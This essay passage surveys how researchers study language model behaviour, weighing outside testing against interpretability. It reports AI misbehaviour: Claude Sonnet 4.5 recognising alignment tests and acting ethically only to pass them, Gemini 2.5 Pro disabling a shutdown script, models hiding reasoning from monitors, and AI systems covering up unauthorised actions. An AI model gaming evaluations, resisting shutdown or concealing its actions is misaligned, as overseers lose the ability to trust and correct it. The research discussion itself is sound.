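Suppose one model never does harm and another does harm whenever the feature appears. The feature appears in 10 percent of real conversations but in only one test prompt in 100,000. After 10,000 random test prompts, there is still a 90 percent chance that the tester has seen no difference between the models. The bound guarantees an average error of at least about 2.3 percentage points. The same argument supports a bound twice as large, because the best single estimate for harm rates of 0 and 10 percent is 5 percent, which is wrong by 5 points for both models.

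A tester who chooses the prompts can simply include snow. The theorem becomes much weaker in that case, with a guaranteed error of only

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This bound depends on ε, not δ. The proof has to assume that the harmful prompts follow no pattern, because otherwise a clever tester could do better than chance. Prompts without a pattern are, on average, as rare in real use as in the test. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error is about two in a million, too small to matter. Srivastava recovers a large gap only by adding cryptographic assumptions and assuming that whoever deploys the model has secret information the tester lacks.

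All of these results assume the worst case, in which the two models are indistinguishable whenever the feature is absent. Srivastava states that typical trained models need not be like this. A real model that mishandles one rare kind of prompt may well mishandle similar, more common ones, and a tester could start from those. The theorem for random sampling therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but test results can still be informative about a particular model.

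### Inputs the tester cannot see

A researcher needs to know the whole prompt to explain an output by it. Users of a commercial chatbot often can't read its system prompt, which may change how the model responds to the text under study. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the model to recommend a doctor whenever a user mentions pain. An experimenter who deletes "pain" will correctly find that the word causes the recommendation. But the word may not have that effect when another company runs the same model with different instructions.

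A service may also route requests between models, for example by sending short questions to a small model and long ones to a large model. If adding a sentence makes the prompt long enough to go to the large model, the measured effect of the sentence includes the effect of changing models. The sentence does change the service's output, but the measurement provides little evidence of how either model responds to it.

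Providers can also update a model without announcing it. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) described commercial models as changing from day to day. Suppose a researcher collects all the responses to the original prompt before an update and all the responses to the edited prompt after it. If the update raises the rate of a behaviour from 30 to 40 percent, an edit with no effect will appear to raise it by 10 percentage points. Sending the two prompts in random order prevents this mistake, although the result is then an average over two models. Auditors can look for such changes by comparing outputs over repeated queries. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that does this to find out whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise model.

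Even with a fixed model and a known prompt, the number of other users' requests can change the output slightly through rounding, as it did in the repeated completions about Richard Feynman. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme case, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines got identical results when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, which is evidence against the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

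*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed controls how the software draws tokens but not this arithmetic. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), changing the hardware, drivers or software libraries can also alter the numbers. Software that keeps the order of additions fixed removes the effect of other users' requests but runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines' version.

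Rounding is rarely a serious problem in experiments with many responses, since it affects the original and edited prompts alike. It matters more when someone runs each prompt once at temperature zero and attributes any difference to the edit. Running an open model on one's own hardware removes almost all of these hidden inputs, but the findings may not apply to the commercial service the question was about.

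### Different processes with the same outputs

A tester could try every possible prompt and still not know how the model produces its answers. Take addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. With 12 numbers there are only 144 sums, so a tester can check them all. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes research on small networks trained on sums of this kind. One group worked out that its network converted addition into rotation around a circle. Another then found that networks can learn more than one procedure for the same task, so a complete list of correct answers does not show which procedure a network uses. Access to probabilities may narrow the possibilities, since two networks can give all the same answers but assign them different probabilities.

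The difference is irrelevant to someone who only wants to predict those 144 answers. It matters for questions about the process itself, or about something the tests did not cover, such as how the network would respond to further training. If two explanations predict different outputs for some untried prompt, the tester can distinguish them by running that prompt. The only explanations such tests cannot distinguish are those that agree on every possible prompt.

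Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. An outside tester could have established that the statement caused the errors. But the errors could mean either that the statement disrupted the model's ability to find the right answer or that the model found the answer and withheld it.

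The outputs rule out some versions of these explanations. A model that always found the right answer and gave the other one would score 0, not 48.1 percent. The actual score fits random guessing, but it also fits a model that answers half the questions normally and reverses the rest. Asking each question many times would help separate these two, because a guessing model would keep changing its answer.

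The researchers found that features inside the model for detecting harm combined with a feature for refusal to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent, even though the harmful statement was still in the prompt. Evidently, the model could still find most of the right answers, but the statement had interfered with selecting them. Outputs alone could not have shown this, but the result doesn't establish that the model reasoned strategically about withholding the answer. Anthropic also asks readers to treat the notes as preliminary.

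### Beliefs that no edit isolates

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. To check this, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, which in this case was a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the concept of evaluation. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 percent of the time.

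Editing the prompts would have been a less direct check, because a more realistic scenario needs different names, details and stakes, and any of these might change the model's behaviour whether or not it detects a test. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the vector may represent other things besides evaluation, and a large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model in unrelated ways. The 8 percent rate is therefore good evidence that the original zero was misleading, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

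A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found cases of this in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The paper's tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. But training doesn't directly require the description to be true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

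Even an accurate description shows only that the belief was present, not that it affected the answer. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, such tools rarely revealed causal links. To show that a belief affected the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes, as in the steering experiment.

### The case for studying behaviour

Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting should be treated as a behavioural science. They attribute its poor reputation partly to people confusing prompt engineering with prompt science. Prompt engineering is the search for wording that works on a particular task, often without trying to understand why it works. Prompt science uses prompts to discover regularities in a model's outputs and to test falsifiable claims, such as that adding "let's think step by step" raises scores on mathematics benchmarks.

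One of their examples concerns ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. After an exploratory study had reported impressive new abilities in GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues varied the tasks systematically. They found that a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding with it, and that it performed much worse on shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, the ones people commonly use online. These results are good evidence, obtained without looking inside the model, that the ability depended on familiar examples from training.

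A paper by Holtzman and colleagues argues for studying behaviour by imagining a "Newformer", a new kind of model that outperforms current ones but has no attention heads. Methods that read attention would be useless on it, while tests of behaviour would still work. Similarly, techniques for visualising the gates in older recurrent networks did not carry over when transformers replaced those networks. Behavioural findings can also guide research into a model's internals. For example, researchers noticed that transformers copy text from their input, and others later found the attention heads that do the copying.

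The paper also proposes a measure of how much a behavioural rule explains:

information = H(output) − H(output | rule's prediction)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions, the uncertainty is 1 bit per question. A rule that predicts the answer correctly 90 percent of the time leaves about 0.47 bits, so it removes about 0.53 bits. For a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt, a complete copy of the model would get the highest possible score without helping anyone understand it. The researchers therefore also favour rules that take few words to state.

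Much of the evidence since then supports the behavioural approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model was supposed to finish a series of mathematics problems. Internal methods take a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the team read its written reasoning and then edited the prompt. When the new prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The team concluded that Gemini had been confused by conflicting instructions.

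That explanation is probably right, and the edit shows that the resistance depended on the ambiguity. But a model with a weak tendency to avoid shutdown might also resist when its instructions conflict and obey when they are firm. To separate these explanations, researchers would need other prompts, such as ones with the same conflict but no threat of shutdown.

Some of Holtzman and Tan's claims are harder to accept. They write that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", and it is true that a fresh run has no memory of earlier experiments. But Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently because it recognised the tests, and this is the kind of observer effect that matters most for safety. They also reject the worry about prompt-hacking, arguing that only a model together with a prompt is a complete system, so a better prompt reveals a real capability of that system. This is reasonable for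 a claim about one system, but it doesn't justify comparing a model given a carefully chosen prompt with a rival given a typical one.

### The case for looking inside

Those who favour internal analysis doubt that good behaviour in tests can ever provide strong assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers understanding what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". The concern has become more pressing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, testers who rely on outputs and written reasoning will miss more.

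Srivastava's results support the doubt about behavioural tests more strongly than they support the alternative, probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internals. The paper uses a theorem to present probes as a way around the limits of outside testing, but the theorem gives the probe's user a sample of prompts from real use that the outside tester lacks. With the same sample, the outside tester could score the outputs directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 740 prompts would be enough to estimate the average harm to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The theorem's formula gives about 39,500 even with a perfect probe, though fewer may be enough. The advantage in the theorem comes from the better sample of prompts.

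Reading activations also has the coverage problem, because activations come from running the model on particular prompts. If snow never appears in the test, a tool that would recognise the model's response to snow has nothing to detect. Internal methods could avoid this in two ways. Researchers could study the weights, which contain everything the model is able to do, but nobody can yet interpret a large model's weights completely. They could also look for traces that a hidden tendency might leave in the activations even when the model is behaving normally. Some evidence for such traces comes from a benchmark of models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents with access to natural-language autoencoders investigated these models more successfully than agents using other methods.

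The methods are far from providing assurance on their own. Circuit tracing gives a satisfying account of only some prompts, and the impossibility theorems also apply to some attribution methods that use a model's gradients. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that near-complete reverse-engineering of networks still seems far out of reach. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data. That expectation was mostly wrong, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. It now recommends trying simple methods such as prompting first and using more complicated ones only when those fail.

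Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand networks' mechanisms, and now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent incidents have included cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations, and attempts to cover up actions the systems were not allowed to take.

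Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision. An investigator with a full record of the incident can often study those features by editing the record and rerunning the model. Internal methods can add the most to the study of the model's unstated reasoning, as the tests of Sonnet 4.5 showed.
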